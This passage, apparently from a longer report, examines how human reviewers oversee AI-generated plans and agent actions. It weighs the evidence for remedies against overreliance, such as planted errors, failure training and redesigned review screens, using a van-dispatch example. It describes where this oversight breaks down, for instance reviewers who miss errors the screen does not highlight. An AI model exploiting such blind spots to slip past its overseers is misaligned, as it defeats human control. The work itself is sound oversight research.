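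Ghosh and colleagues tested a simpler version on AI-written plans. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, for which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both kinds may not have helped, and may even have done harm. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions, so a company that relied on its staff's preferences might pick the less effective kind.

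These participants answered questions about an existing plan, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people make their own judgment before seeing a plan. It also concerned writing, where a reader can often tell from the draft whether an assumption was wrong. For van 7, asking "What does this schedule take for granted?" helps only if the dispatcher can find out how old the reading is.

The dispatcher can't write a whole schedule first, because that takes her about 21 minutes, but she could answer a smaller question, such as which vans should stay near the depot. If the planner then sends one of those vans across town, the software could hold the schedule until she has dealt with the conflict. This would catch van 7's trip even if she were about to click "accept" without looking. But if the screen shows 60 percent and no time, she will leave van 7 off her list, and the planner's schedule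 will appear to confirm her judgement.

### Planted errors

Reviewers may not read even a good screen, and a company can check whether they do by planting errors of its own. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons or other forbidden objects to X-ray images of real bags. A screener who reports one learns that it was artificial, and the airport records how many each screener finds. Mitchell and colleagues, who call such items canaries, recommend planting known errors in the work of AI agents too. They cite two studies of the airport technique, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) and Buser and colleagues (2025), which both examine whether its records are a good measure of screeners' performance.

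The number of planted errors limits how precisely they can measure one person's catch rate. Suppose the dispatcher's software plants one bad schedule per shift, and she catches six of the first ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for her true catch rate is about 26 to 88 percent. After 100 planted errors and 60 catches, the interval narrows to about 50 to 70 percent, but that takes 100 shifts. A company can learn much sooner how its dispatchers do as a group by pooling their results.

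Planting errors may also keep reviewers checking, because it makes errors more common. If half a percent of the planner's schedules are bad, as in the earlier example, she gets about one bad schedule every four shifts. Planting one per shift makes bad schedules about five times as common. She also learns immediately when she has missed a planted error, whereas a real one may not be discovered for hours.

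An experiment suggests that experiencing an unannounced failure could help people catch later ones. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used a version of the life-support simulation in which an aid normally raised an alarm for each fault. They warned everyone that the aid could fail. During 100 minutes of work, it reported the first nine faults but not the tenth, which 80 percent of the students who had received only the warning missed. Three faults later, the aid again failed to report a fault, and only 22.2 percent of these students missed it.

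One bad experience therefore seems to have had a much larger effect than a warning. But the percentages come from about ten people, and the second failure followed soon after the first. The students were also responding to a fault in the simulated cabin, and a dispatcher who knows that some errors are planted might take them less seriously. A direct test of planting errors would compare reviewers who receive them for months with reviewers who don't, and count the real errors each group catches.

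The technique has drawbacks besides the time people spend on artificial errors. The software must never send out a planted schedule that the dispatcher accepts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. A dispatcher who rejected every schedule would catch every planted error, so the company also has to count how many good schedules she refuses. If all the planted errors are double bookings, she may become very good at finding those but no better at finding other errors.

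### Training that includes failures

Bahner and colleagues' other group experienced silent failures during training, when the aid missed two of their ten faults. The experimenter told them after each session how many faults they had found. When the aid first failed to report a fault in the test, 18.2 percent of them missed it, compared with 80 percent of the group that had only been warned. The group that had experienced failures had also checked the system's readings more often while all seemed well, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

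At the end of the test, the aid reported a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Training with missed alarms had made students watch for missed alarms but had not made them check diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had trained with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't check the system any more often when no alarm was showing.

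The dispatcher's training should therefore include both missing warnings and bad schedules. If she has practised only with planner crashes, she may notice a crash quickly but still accept van 7's trip. The benefit of practice may be even narrower, so that practising with old battery readings doesn't prepare her for a wrong address. These experiments didn't compare different faults within a schedule.

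Failure training reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In Manzey's later experiment, students who had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis made 97.4 percent of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Fewer of them followed a later wrong diagnosis, although two still did. The review's claim is right if it means that some people will always err, but it is too strong as a reason not to train. The later failure came at most two hours after the first, so the experiment can't show how often a dispatcher would need a refresher.

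Practising by hand preserves the skill the dispatcher needs for taking over. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI help. The dispatcher could practise on recordings of past shifts, including the morning when van 7 stopped reporting, instead of writing schedules during a live shift. She could write nearly three schedules in an hour, and a mistake would strand nobody. The company would have to pay for that hour and find someone to cover the vans.

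### Remedies proposed for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies in six groups: friction at the moment of decision, choices about what needs approval, monitoring of the reviewer, training, scheduling, and the design of the overseer's job. They argue for using these remedies but report no experiment of their own. The evidence from AI agents and AI-written plans covers some remedies much better than others.

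| Remedy | Evidence from AI agents or AI-written plans |
|---|---|
| Better displays | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: people found errors faster but were hardly more accurate |
| Questions about the plan's assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues: less overreliance in writing tasks |
| Approval of individual steps | He and colleagues: supervision caught more wrong itineraries, but most still passed |
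| Automated checks before or instead of human review | Anthropic: the check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did |
| Planted errors | Anthropic: one planted command per tester measured checking, but could not show whether repeated planting improves it |
| Own judgement first | Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into AI-assisted decisions |
| Practice without AI, and training with failures | The experiments described here used older kinds of automation |

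The inventory doesn't list exposure to failures as a separate remedy. Its nearest equivalent is training in what kinds of error to expect, which resembles the warning that did little for Bahner's students. *Babysitting AI Agents* reports that people who had experienced an agent's failures rated them as more noticeable than did people who only thought them plausible. This doesn't show that failure training works, because people can report only the failures they noticed, so they were bound to rate those failures as noticeable.

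A remedy can help without making anyone a better reviewer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents. The choice of method had a larger effect on how often users were exposed to problematic actions than on their ability to correct them. Reducing exposure is useful, but it doesn't support the claim that good design makes approvers reliable judges.

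### A new screen for the dispatcher

With these remedies, a replanning cycle in the dispatch office could go like this:

1. Before the schedule appears, the screen lists the ten vans with the oldest battery reading first. Van 7 is at the top: "60 percent at 9:40, now probably 24 to 60."
2. The dispatcher marks the vans that she would keep near the depot.
3. The software checks the schedule for double bookings and sends any it finds back to the planner.
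4. The schedule appears. Each trip shows the charge that it assumes and the charge that it needs, and the software highlights any trip that conflicts with her marks.
5. A separate panel shows what has changed since the nine o'clock schedule, and what else will happen if she accepts, such as the loss of charging slots.

One schedule in each shift contains a planted error. The reviewer also spends an hour each month on a recorded shift in which the planner fails in several ways.

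Suppose she needs 90 seconds for her own judgement, 20 seconds for each of three highlighted vans and 10 seconds for each of the other seven. The total is 220 seconds, compared with 200 for the old review. To make room for her own judgement, she gives seven vans half the time they used to get, so she is now more likely to miss an error in a trip that the software doesn't highlight.

| Error | Would the new screen expose it? |
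|---|---|
| Van 7's old battery reading | Yes, from the range and probably from her own marks |
| Van 4 due at two addresses at once | Yes, before she sees the schedule |
| The pharmacy delivery slipping five minutes per cycle | Yes, from the comparison with nine o'clock |
| Accepting cancels the charging slots | Yes, but only because a designer thought to list them |
| A faulty sensor that keeps reporting 60 percent when the charge is 25 | No |
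| A new delivery promise that a colleague made by phone and never entered | No, unless she has heard about it |
| A bridge that closes after she accepts | No |

Designers have already anticipated the errors that the screen exposes, so they could often change the planner to prevent them. Software that can display "now probably 24 to 60" for van 7 can also stop it from being sent on a trip that needs 40. That would be safer than relying on the reviewer to read the line, although she would still be useful when she knows something the software doesn't, for instance that the van has been parked all morning and can make the trip.

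The faulty sensor is harder to catch because its reading is only a minute old, so the screen puts van 7 near the bottom of the list, shows a narrow range around 60 percent and highlights nothing. A dispatcher who remembers that the van left half charged and has been in the hills since nine might still object, but one who relies on the new screen would probably accept the trip with more confidence than before.
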